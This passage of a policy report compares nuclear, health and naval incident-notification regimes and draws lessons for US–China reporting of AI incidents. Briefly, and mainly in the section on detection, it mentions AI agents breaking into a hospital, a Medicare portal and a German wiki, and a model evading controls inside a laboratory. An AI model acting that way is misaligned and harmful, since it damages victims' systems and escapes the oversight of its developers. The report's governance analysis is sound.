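On a favourable reading, the convention works for civil accidents because other countries can detect the radiation. A government that expects its neighbours to find out within days gains little by staying silent and can at least look responsible by reporting the accident first. Fukushima fits this account, but nobody has admitted to causing the ruthenium cloud, even though it was very probably civil and hundreds of instruments detected it.

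The 1986 and 2017 cases may have ended differently because the first involved more harm. The Soviet government admitted the accident after hours of questions about a dangerous cloud that was still spreading. The 2017 cloud was harmless and soon gone, so foreign governments had little reason to start a serious dispute over it. Detection seems to lead to an admission only when the event is bad enough for other governments to insist on one.

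The less favourable reading, that the convention has rarely faced a government with something to hide, seems closer to the truth, although the evidence is thin. Fukushima was too public to be much of a test. Russia had things to hide at Nyonoksa and probably at Mayak, and the convention produced no notification that anyone outside Russia could use. But neither case is a clear violation, because the threshold for notification is so vague. A numerical threshold might have let other governments show that Russia had broken a rule, though it would not have made Russia more candid.

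The convention has been more useful as a set of working arrangements. The IAEA runs a 24-hour emergency centre, maintains the list of contact points and holds exercises, including a 2005 simulation of a serious accident at the Cernavoda plant in Romania. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the centre also helps with events outside the convention's strict scope. In 2017 it could collect Europe's ruthenium data without waiting for anyone to admit responsibility. The United States and China have no equivalent for AI, and a channel between the two governments would not automatically create one.

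### What could replace the radiation monitor

Radiation from a nuclear accident is unusually easy for other countries to detect, because it crosses borders whatever the responsible government wants and air filters can pick it up. The isotopes give information about the source, and wind patterns help show where it came from. AI incidents vary much more in the evidence they leave.

| Event | What people abroad could detect | Who would probably know first |
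|---|---|---|
| A reactor releases radioactive gas | Isotopes in air filters, usually within days | The plant's operator |
| An AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital | Log entries and network addresses, if the hospital keeps and checks them | The hospital or the developer |
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Usually nothing until someone uses or publishes the copy | The developer, if it notices |
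| A model evades its controls inside a laboratory | Usually nothing | The developer's staff, if they notice |

The case of the agent in the hospital is the most similar to Chernobyl, because the evidence appears in the victim's country. Even so, victims don't always detect intrusions. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but no Australian system raised an alert about the agent in the Medicare portal. Unlike a radioactive cloud, an intruder can also delete or disguise its traces.

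Logs are also weaker evidence of their source than isotopes are. Hugging Face had plenty of logs but still needed OpenAI's evidence to explain its intrusion. In the ruthenium case, scientists could work towards the source without Russia's help. Victims of an AI agent who try to find its source without the rival's cooperation may trace it to a rented server and then need that cooperation to go further.

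Incidents that stay inside a laboratory are even harder to detect. Reactor faults that stay within a plant's containment are also invisible from abroad, but the 1986 convention mostly does not cover them, which is reasonable because they do not contaminate other countries. A contained AI incident can still matter elsewhere. If a model has learned to get around a common type of safeguard, other developers may be running similar models behind the same safeguard, and a copy of the model may later leave the laboratory. Foreign governments would have good reason to want to know about such an incident but almost no means of detecting it.

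People can partly make up for the lack of instruments. Employees told Reuters about the agents that had taken over a German wiki, and intelligence agencies presumably watch foreign laboratories. But while Sweden could confront Moscow with a radiation reading from a rooftop in Uppsala, a government that learns of a laboratory accident from a spy may be unable to press for a report without exposing the spy.

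Nyonoksa shows the risk of relying on monitors that the suspected government controls. Logs in a developer's data centre would be the best record of an AI incident, but they would be as easy to withhold as the data from Dubna and Kirov. Evidence held by the victims is safer. Article 8 of the nuclear convention offers a limited precedent. A country that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear state outside the convention can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system for it. The AI counterpart would be to help countries without leading developers detect intrusions in their hospitals, power grids and government offices.

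Pooling the evidence would help too. Locating the ruthenium release required measurements from many European stations. Similarly, a dozen small break-ins might look unrelated until somebody compared the logs and found the same passwords or servers in all of them. Logs are more sensitive than air measurements, because they can contain private information and show an attacker where the defences are weak. European allies might share logs among themselves, but the United States and China would probably exchange only a few details of a particular incident.

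A simpler improvement is to keep logs for longer. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in 12 weeks after it happened. A victim that deletes its logs after a month would have nothing to check such a late message against.

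## Disease outbreaks: the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are the main international rules on disease outbreaks. They bind almost every country, and reports go to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. The regulations give officials a short procedure for deciding whether to report, whereas the 1986 nuclear convention left each government to interpret one vague phrase.

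The 1969 version of the regulations required states to report only the diseases on a list, which by 2002 had shrunk to cholera, plague and yellow fever. That November, people in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong began to fall ill with an unfamiliar pneumonia, later named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The regulations did not oblige China to report it, because the list could not include a disease that was still unknown. WHO heard rumours and asked about them, and the Chinese government supplied its first figures in February 2003. The virus reached Hong Kong later that month and went on to kill nearly 800 people worldwide.

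Governments had already spent a decade redrafting the regulations. SARS pushed them to finish, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), part of a review that WHO's members requested after COVID-19. Governments agreed on the new text in 2005, and it took effect in 2007.

### From a list to a procedure

The new regulations do contain a definition. Governments must report anything that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. That is about as vague as the nuclear convention's threshold. But officials don't have to apply it directly, because an annex tells them what to do with each event. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations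 (2005)* (2024) reproduces the current version:

- Governments must report every case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. This is an always-notify list.
- Officials must put outbreaks of certain other diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, through four questions.
- They must do the same with any other event of potential international concern, even if they don't know the cause.

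Officials answer four questions about the event: Does it have a serious impact on public health? Is it unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If they answer "yes" to any two, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.

The 24 hours start when officials finish their assessment, and national authorities have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report. A government can therefore take three days to notify WHO after its national authorities first hear of an outbreak. Ministers may also influence the decision. In Britain, the office that contacts WHO first seeks the health department's approval, even for a disease that must always be reported, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

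As an example, this table applies the questions to the evidence available on 31 December 2019 about the outbreak of pneumonia, later known as COVID-19, in the Chinese city of Wuhan.

| Question | Evidence on 31 December 2019 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | 27 known cases of pneumonia, some of them severe | Probably yes |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | Nobody had identified the cause, and usual treatments had failed | Yes |
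| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Wuhan has an international airport, but no known patient had travelled abroad | Arguable |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | SARS had led to restrictions in 2003, and foreign health authorities were already asking about Wuhan | Yes |

The last answer relies on guidance in the annex, which counts requests for information from foreign officials or international media as a reason to say "yes". A leak can therefore help make an outbreak notifiable.

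By then, genetic sequencing had also found signs of a new coronavirus resembling SARS. A confirmed case of SARS would have required a report whatever the answers to the questions. A close relative of SARS was not on the always-notify list, just as SARS had not been on the 1969 list, but the questions covered it.

### How officials in different countries answered

A procedure improves on a definition only if officials in different countries get similar results from it. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested this in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011) by sending ten invented events to the national contact points of 193 countries. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 contact points replied, answering the four questions for each event and then saying whether their government should notify WHO. Seven public health experts did the same exercise, and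 the researchers accepted an answer as the standard if at least five experts gave it.

| Invented events | The experts' decision | Offices that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A SARS-like pneumonia that killed health workers; arsenic in drinking water; failing HIV drugs; a case of wild polio; a toxin in wheat | Notify | Median 82% (range 76–91%) |
| A moderate rise in dengue; a bacterial infection resistant to all antibiotics; accidental blast and burn injuries; one other event | Do not notify | Median 51% (range 42–60%) |
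| An outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals | No agreement | 78% of offices would have notified |

Most offices agreed on the clearly alarming events. They split roughly in half on the events that the experts would not have reported, and many of these disputes were about terms that have no threshold. Whether a rise in dengue is "serious" depends on its size, and the annex gives no figure. Offices also disagreed about whether a completely drug-resistant infection was "unexpected", since resistance has been growing for years. They disagreed most often on the question about international spread.

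The offices did not fully agree even about events on the always-notify list. No event got more than 91 percent agreement, so at least 9 percent of the offices did not say that a case of wild polio had to be reported. The survey may have confused some of them by making them answer the four questions about polio too.

Nearly two-thirds of the offices broke the two-yes rule at least once. On balance, they reported less often than their own answers required. This may have been sensible, because following the rule strictly would have raised more false alarms without catching significantly more of the events that the experts wanted reported.

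Rival states would probably agree less in a real emergency, because these officials answered anonymously about hypothetical events and had nothing to lose. If a government chose the answers that suited it in a borderline case, other governments would struggle to prove bad faith, because honest officials also disagree about such cases.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the same procedure on 175 real events. One investigator answered the four questions using only information available at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, that 46 of the events had been of international concern. The procedure would have led to reports of 44 of those 46, but also of 80 of the other 129, so nearly two in three reports would have been false alarms.

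The investigator's answers about seriousness matched the experts' later judgement only half the time. Anyone drafting rules on AI may face the same problem, since the EU's law and most descriptions of the American-Chinese channel refer to "serious" incidents. Gomez and colleagues ran into it with their AI criteria, which were partly modelled on the health regulations.

Both studies accept false alarms in order to miss very little, which is reasonable for disease. A government notifies WHO, which generally keeps the information from other countries until it has confirmed international spread or the danger clearly requires wider action, so its staff can look into a false alarm quietly. If the United States and China reported AI incidents to each other, a false alarm would go straight to the rival.

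### Rumours, confirmation and silence

Before 2007, WHO depended heavily on what governments chose to report. Now it can also act on news reports, messages from doctors and other unofficial sources. Its software for scanning public sources supports more than 110 countries, according to WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm* (2026). Governments must also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, if they find evidence of a danger in another country through infected travellers or contaminated goods.

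WHO has to ask the government concerned about an unofficial report before acting on it. The government then has 24 hours to reply, or at least acknowledge the request, and must send whatever information it has within the same period. If it refuses WHO's help and the risk is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

The regulations call the government's reply "verification", which is misleading because the government under suspicion is the one confirming or denying the event. WHO can offer to help investigate on site, but the government can decline.

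The regulations set no penalty for staying silent or answering falsely. A government's main worry is that others will find out and stop believing it. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 5 percent of officials at the national contact points said they had at some point decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. Most of their reasons were ordinary, such as a late assessment or an outbreak that seemed purely local, but one official wrote "maybe fear of its impact". The true figure may be higher, since officials had little reason to admit such a decision. Officials outside these offices can also block a report.

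A government may also fail to report an outbreak because it doesn't know about it. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* explains that timely reporting depends on a country's ability to detect an outbreak as well as its willingness to report it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has had an Ebola epidemic since at least May 2026, when WHO declared it an international emergency. By 29 October there were 10,351 confirmed cases and 5,340 deaths. Health authorities say that surveillance of Ebola in Africa has received too little investment, according to UA.News' *IPPPR warns of risk of a new global health crisis* (2026). A penalty for late reports would do little to speed up reporting from a country that lacks the laboratories to detect an outbreak.

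### Wuhan, 2019–20

WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak within about a day of the first official notices to the city's hospitals, without being notified by the Chinese government. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) identifies three routes by which the news reached WHO. Taiwan's disease control agency saw a news report and emailed WHO. WHO's scanning software picked up a machine translation of the same report on ProMED, a website where specialists share news of outbreaks. WHO's office in China noticed a bulletin on the Wuhan health commission's website.

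| Date | WHO | Chinese authorities and scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December | | Wuhan's health commission sends two urgent notices to hospitals, and they leak |
| 31 December | Learns of the outbreak | The commission announces 27 cases |
| 1 January | Asks for information | Wuhan closes the market where many patients had been |
| 2 January | Repeats the request and offers help | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the whole genome |
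| 3 January | Asks for verification under the regulations | Officials brief WHO on 44 cases |
| 5 January | Alerts all governments | Scientists submit a complete genome to a public database |
| 11 January | Confirms that it has received genetic sequences | The genome becomes public |
| 20 January | Begins its first mission to Wuhan | Experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people |

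WHO first stated in its timeline that China had reported the cases to it, as *From outbreak to pandemic* (2020) recorded at the time. In June, WHO (2020) replaced that timeline with one stating that its China office had found the announcement online.

It is hard to say whether China missed a deadline. If WHO's message of 1 January counted as a request for verification, China replied about a day late. The Independent Panel describes that message as a request for information and dates the formal verification request to 3 January, the day China replied. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) reports that WHO's headquarters had told its China office on 31 December to seek verification. China could also argue that it met the notification deadline. If its national authorities first heard of the outbreak on 31 December, the three days allowed for assessment and notification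 ended on 3 January.

The delays after 3 January did more harm. The regulations require a government to keep sending timely and sufficiently detailed information, including laboratory results. Yet a genome became public only nine days after the virus was sequenced in Wuhan. On 14 January, WHO was still relaying the Chinese authorities' preliminary finding of "no clear evidence" that the virus spread between people. On 20 January, Chinese experts confirmed that it did and that health workers had caught it. Wuhan placed few restrictions on travel until it locked down on 23 January.

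The Independent Panel, which said it did not intend to assign blame, found that information about cases came too slowly and that some of the duties to share it were "too vague". It also concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus and that the regulations held back rapid action. On 23 January, WHO's emergency committee split evenly over whether to recommend declaring an emergency, WHO's highest alarm, partly because there was no intermediate level of warning. WHO declared the emergency on 30 January.

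Even then, most governments waited, and the Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". Faster reporting by China would therefore not have been enough by itself, though it would still have helped countries that were ready to act.

### South Africa and Omicron, 2021

South Africa reported much faster and suffered travel bans as a result. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a heavily mutated form of the coronavirus. South Africa told WHO on 24 November and made the discovery public a day later. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries that evening, before WHO had named the variant Omicron. The European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. The American restrictions covered eight countries, some of which had found no cases.

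The bans did not cover every country where the virus was present. Dutch authorities later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report, but the United States did not impose a similar ban on travellers from the Netherlands. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing. WHO advised against blanket bans, but the United States kept its restrictions until 31 December.

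Governments that closed their borders could say that they knew little about Omicron and wanted time to prepare. That was reasonable in the first few days, but less so once the variant had appeared in Europe and North America. The health regulations let countries go beyond WHO's advice if they can justify doing so, but there is no penalty for a bad justification.

The fourth question in the annex makes this problem worse. A significant risk of travel or trade restrictions counts towards the duty to report, so a government may have to report an outbreak partly because reporting it could be expensive. This is useful to other countries, which want to hear about such events, but it gives the reporting government nothing in return. Officials elsewhere could easily conclude from South Africa's experience that it is safer to delay reporting.

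### Sverdlovsk and the biological weapons declarations

The current regulations cover outbreaks of any origin, so they apply in principle to an accident in a military laboratory. The best-known accident of this kind happened in April 1979, long before these regulations existed, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

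American officials raised their suspicions publicly in 1980, but outsiders could not settle the matter because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it from meat. Soviet doctors presented the official explanation in the United States in 1988, and some American scientists found it plausible. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, did not acknowledge that the military was responsible until 1992. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

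The 1969 regulations did not list anthrax. Under the current ones, a cluster of deaths from inhaled anthrax would count as serious and unusual, so the Soviet government would have had to report it. WHO could also have asked the government to confirm rumours of an outbreak. But the government could have met the deadline by promptly blaming bad meat, and WHO could not have entered the military site to check. The regulations are much better at revealing outbreaks than at exposing false explanations of them.

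The Soviet government had a strong reason to lie, because its secret weapons programme broke the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual declarations as a confidence-building measure, and in 1991 they expanded the forms. The declarations now cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories, past weapons work and unusual outbreaks. Because they come only once a year, they are too slow to warn anyone. At best they give other governments a record to compare with later events.

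The convention had 189 parties in early 2026, but only about half have sent declarations in recent years. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) also describes a lack of analysis of the declarations, restricted access to many of them, and doubts about whether they are complete and accurate. Taking part is weak evidence of compliance, since the Soviet Union submitted declarations from the first round in 1987 while its weapons programme continued.

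Governments are still trying to improve the system. A working group on strengthening the convention met again in August 2026, with confidence-building among its seven topics, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A yearly exchange of declarations about military AI would face the same difficulty. A government could describe its harmless projects at length and leave out a dangerous one, and its rival could not easily tell.

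### The 2025 amendments and the American withdrawal

Amendments to the health regulations took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The annex now lists clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause among the events that officials must assess using the four questions. The Wuhan outbreak closely fits this description, although the old wording already covered events of unknown cause. The added phrase makes it harder for an official to claim that the rule was unclear.

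Several other changes replace "may" with "should". Officials who lack enough information to answer the four questions now "should" keep WHO informed. If a government refuses WHO's help with a sufficiently grave risk, WHO now "should" tell other countries about it. The changes also add a new top level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but governments rejected a lower level that would have allowed earlier warnings.

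The amendments did not add penalties. The United States and the European Union had wanted a body closer to a compliance mechanism, but the new committee on implementation can only encourage cooperation and help countries learn from each other. Governments also remain largely free to impose travel restrictions like those that followed the Omicron report, although WHO's head can now help the countries involved discuss them.

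The United States had started the negotiations in January 2022, when the Biden administration submitted a package of proposals. The Trump administration formally rejected the result on 18 July 2025 (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). Ten other countries rejected it, but seven of the eleven did so because they needed parliamentary approval first. The American objection was political and concerned national sovereignty.

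Trump had already given a year's notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO altogether. The notice period has ended, but WHO had not confirmed the withdrawal by May 2026, according to CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026). The United States still owed about $260 million, and diplomats seemed to prefer to leave its status unclear. Countries outside WHO can be parties to the health regulations, so the earlier version may still bind the United States.

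China did not reject the amendments, so the United States and China, which are now negotiating over AI incidents, follow different versions of the health regulations. A dangerous outbreak in either country would probably have to be reported under both versions. In practice, it is less clear whether American officials would promptly report one to the World Health Organization, which their president says the country has left.

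## Encounters between warships and aircraft

When two warships nearly collide, neither government needs to notify the other, because both crews were there. Naval agreements therefore deal mostly with how crews should behave and how the two sides discuss an encounter afterwards. The United States signed one with the Soviet Union in 1972 that seems to have made encounters safer. A looser agreement with China, signed in 1998, was little help when an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001.

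### The 1972 agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over them, shone searchlights at their bridges and aimed weapons at them in mock attacks. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, the former US Navy lawyer Pedrozo (2012) recounts that in May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes over the American aircraft carrier Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the bomber. The United States had proposed talks that March, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970.

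The negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, gives the credit to the naval staffs, who kept the discussion practical and out of the political limelight. The two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The Federation of American Scientists, an American research group, summarises its main rules:

- Ships must avoid collisions and must not interfere with the other side's formations.
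- Ships that are watching the other side must keep a safe distance.
- Crews must not stage mock attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or light up their bridges.
- Pilots must approach with great caution and must not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Ships must use recognized signals when they manoeuvre near each other.
- Each side must give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

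The agreement also required a set of flag signals for the two navies, according to JIIA, a Japanese research institute. A captain could communicate directly with the other ship instead of going through the two governments. After an incident, the governments exchanged information through the naval attachés at each embassy.

Delegations from the two navies also met every year to review incidents. Before the first meeting, in May 1973, the American admiral in charge told his team to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to be "absolutely, completely honest", according to the naval historian Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). That meeting produced a protocol banning the two navies from making mock attacks on each other's merchant ships.

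### The distance they left out

The Soviet Union wanted the agreement to set a minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The United States refused, so it only requires ships to remain "well clear" of each other. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement was possible only because Soviet negotiators accepted general rules of conduct, with a promise that the two sides could return to the question of distance later.

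American officials also worried about intelligence-gathering. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, a memo written between the two rounds of talks, Sonnenfeldt (1971) wanted any American position to protect "our operational and intelligence interests". A fixed minimum distance could have kept American crews too far away to gather intelligence. The two countries never agreed on a distance, and in 2016 the head of the Russian parliament's defence committee was still complaining that there wasn't one.

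The two navies never agreed on a minimum distance, but the yearly review partly made up for this by letting them work out from actual cases what counted as too close. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". Soviet officers objected to the way American pilots closed in on their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Winkler (2022) describes both examples in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

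### Fewer incidents, and a collision

Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He does not define an incident, and relations between the two countries were improving anyway, so the agreement may not explain the whole drop. It faced a harder test in the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support allies on opposite sides. There were no serious incidents between them.

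Crews did not always follow the rules. *Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves, 1993) reports that Soviet aircraft staged more than 30 mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in the Black Sea in August 1979. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, the Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement did not ease tension but "merely changed the form of confrontation". This may be true, but the two navies wanted a less dangerous form of confrontation.

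The yearly review continued even when relations were very bad. In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of repeated harassment of the USS Harlan County, and American officials considered postponing the next meeting. A Pentagon legal adviser argued that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and that the Soviet Union might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish outings. Soviet delegates repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

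In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its navy then harassed the American and Japanese ships in the recovery operation. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. The American fleet commander recalled that the harassment stopped.

The procedure could not prevent two collisions on 12 February 1988. The American warships Yorktown and Caron had entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of "innocent passage", which lets ships cross another country's coastal waters if they do nothing threatening. The Soviet government did not allow foreign warships to do this in the Black Sea. Soviet crews warned by radio that they had orders to strike the American ships, then bumped both, causing minor damage at most. Better communication would not have helped, because the collisions were deliberate. The CIA thought the Soviet political leadership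 had almost certainly approved the action.

The 1972 agreement applied to the high seas and did not settle who could enter coastal waters. Part of the legal dispute came from a difference between the English and Russian texts of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The English text let a country restrict foreign ships' routes only for the safety of navigation, while the Russian text could be read as allowing other reasons too. In September 1989 the two governments agreed on a common interpretation, under which warships did not need permission to enter coastal waters. The United States then told the Soviet Union that it had no reason to keep testing this right in Soviet waters. In 1993, Aceves reported no further entries by American warships into Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea.

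### An agreement to hold meetings

The agreement with China also followed a dangerous encounter. In October 1994, aircraft from the American carrier Kitty Hawk tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea, and Chinese fighters flew within sight of them. An American officer in Beijing later received a warning that Chinese forces would shoot to kill next time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Encounters Routine for U.S. Patrol Missions*, the episode worried the two governments enough to start negotiating.

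The result was the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998. "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998) gives the full text, which is mostly about arranging meetings.

| | United States–Soviet Union, 1972 | United States–China, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for crews | Detailed rules for ships and aircraft | None |
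| Signals | International signals and a special set of flags | None, though delegations may discuss communication between ships |
| Advance notice of dangerous activities | Usually three to five days | None |
| After an incident | Information goes through naval attachés | A special meeting, if both sides agree to one |
| Yearly meeting | Reviews incidents and how the agreement is working | Discusses topics that both sides have approved |

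Under the Chinese agreement, either side can keep an embarrassing incident off the agenda. The details of the discussions are confidential, which may encourage the two sides to speak frankly but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the meetings achieve anything.

The United States was at least partly responsible for the lack of rules. In the mid-1990s, some people called for a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement, but American officials rejected the idea, according to Pedrozo, who worked at the Pentagon during the negotiations. His own objections, published in 2012, were that such an agreement would treat China's navy as the equal of America's and that the two countries disagreed about the law.

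The legal dispute concerns the exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from a country's coast. China believes it can restrict foreign military activity there, including surveillance, while the United States believes any country may patrol and gather intelligence there without permission. Pedrozo feared that China would demand a minimum distance, as the Soviet Union had, and use it to push American patrols away. He was arguing against an agreement, so his account of China's intentions is not neutral.

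### The collision near Hainan

At 9.07 am on 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese naval fighter collided about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan 26 minutes later with 24 people on board.

China did not notify the United States, so American officials had to contact the Chinese authorities to learn that the crew was safe. Calls on the hotline between the two capitals went unanswered. China announced the collision about 13 hours after it happened. An American officer first saw the crew around midnight on 3 April, and China held them for 11 days. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) gives this timeline.

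Both governments quickly knew there had been a collision, but they disagreed about the cause. China said the EP-3 had suddenly swerved into its fighter. The American commander in the Pacific said the EP-3, a large, slow plane, had been flying straight when the fighter hit it. The Congressional Research Service thought the Chinese pilot had probably made a fatal mistake during a close pass. American officials had protested about unsafe interceptions in the months before the collision, but the interceptions continued.

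The 1998 agreement played little part in the crisis. On the fifth day, the Pentagon suggested that the agreement might provide a basis for discussing the collision, but diplomats and political leaders negotiated the crew's release. The two militaries met in Guam that September for a special meeting under the agreement. The Los Angeles Times reported that the agreement covered mostly warships, but the text also mentions air forces. The bigger problem was that it had no rules for pilots and no emergency procedure.

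China later relied more on civilian vessels. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships forced the American surveillance ship Impeccable to make an emergency stop while Chinese government vessels looked on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* (2009) described the 1998 agreement as inadequate for this kind of dispute and expressed hope for something closer to the agreement with the Soviet Union. But as Pedrozo points out, rules that bound only the two navies would not have applied to cargo ships.

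### Rules, suspension and new talks

In November 2014 the two defence ministries signed two legally non-binding memoranda. One set out rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, which the ministries extended to encounters between aircraft in 2015. The other was about notifying each other of major military activities. It initially covered defence policy announcements and the observation of exercises, but it did not create a duty to report accidents.

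The new rules did not prevent a later rise in dangerous flying. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China blamed American patrols.

By then the talks had also broken down. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by suspending several military channels, including the talks under the 1998 agreement.

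On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian airship blown off course, while the United States called it a spy balloon. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart immediately after the shootdown, but China refused the call and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. China had publicly explained the balloon only after the Pentagon announced its presence. An earlier message might have been more convincing, though the United States would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

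Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military communication in November 2023, although contact remained limited, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. The maritime talks have since become regular again. In November 2024, China refused a defence ministers' meeting because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime talks went ahead, according to Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*. The most recent session took place in Shanghai the same week as the November 2026 summit. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officials reviewed how the two sides had applied the 2014 rules over the past year.

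A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. The Pentagon said that officials discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but it gave no details of any agreement, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. American accounts called this the group's first meeting and China called it the fourth, probably counting from October 2020, when officials launched a group with almost the same name. A Singapore researcher said then, in the South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention*, that the group could be effective only if both sides kept it going despite politics, and the suspension in 2022 supported that view.

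### Why the results differed

One explanation is that the American and Soviet fleets were comparable and both sides feared escalation. The Soviet Navy had 25 cruisers to America's nine, and the world's largest submarine fleet. In early 2012, by contrast, China had no aircraft carrier in service and the United States had 11. China now has the world's largest navy by number of ships, but its encounters with American forces have not become reliably safer. Whether each side is exposed to the same behaviour may matter more. In 1988 the US defence secretary told the Senate that Soviet intelligence ships were operating just outside American territorial waters, which were then three miles wide. Chinese forces operate near the American mainland much less often than American forces do near China, so China has less to gain from rules that protect patrols.

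Another explanation is that the American and Soviet navies protected their contacts from politics. The reviews of 1980 and the early 1980s support this, and an American delegate thought that the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because it set the navy apart from the other Soviet services. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009) describes how crises over Taiwan, the Belgrade embassy bombing and the EP-3 damaged military contacts with China. But political leaders have to allow such protection, as civilian officials at the Pentagon did when they decided that the 1980 review should go ahead. The Soviet contacts may also have survived because both governments already wanted the agreement. The maritime talks of November 2024 show that contacts with China can sometimes survive a dispute.

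A third possibility is that China thinks rules for safe encounters would legitimise American patrols near its coast. After the EP-3 collision, President Jiang Zemin demanded an end to the surveillance flights, and making them safer would not have met that demand. The Soviet case is some of the best evidence that such disagreements matter. With the same yearly meetings in place, the American and Soviet navies mostly avoided trouble on the high seas but collided in waters where their governments disagreed about the right to be there. The confrontations over innocent passage in the Black Sea stopped after the governments agreed on the law.

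The legal dispute therefore seems to explain more than fleet size or the quality of the contacts does, but not everything. American officials also opposed detailed rules in the 1990s, and China accepted some in 2014 without dropping its objection to the patrols.

### What could carry over to AI

The 1972 agreement did not specify a distance, which suggests that two rivals can manage without an exact threshold if they regularly discuss real cases. American and Chinese officials could likewise go through known break-ins by AI agents each year and say which ones should have led to a call, until each side had a reasonable idea of what the other considered serious. Godek and Elmgren propose modelling an AI dialogue on the 1998 agreement, but the review under the 1972 agreement is a better model for this task because its purpose was to discuss incidents.

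Naval encounters offer little evidence of whether a government would disclose an AI incident that its rival had not noticed. Naval crews saw the same encounter, usually knew which country the other ship or aircraft came from, and could often film it, whereas an AI incident may be visible to only one side. Even when both sides saw what happened, they could disagree about who caused it, as they did after the EP-3 collision.

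The balloon case is closer to an AI incident because the United States could see the balloon and knew where it came from, but could not easily tell whether it was off course or spying. A conversation might have been most useful at that point, but China refused to have one.

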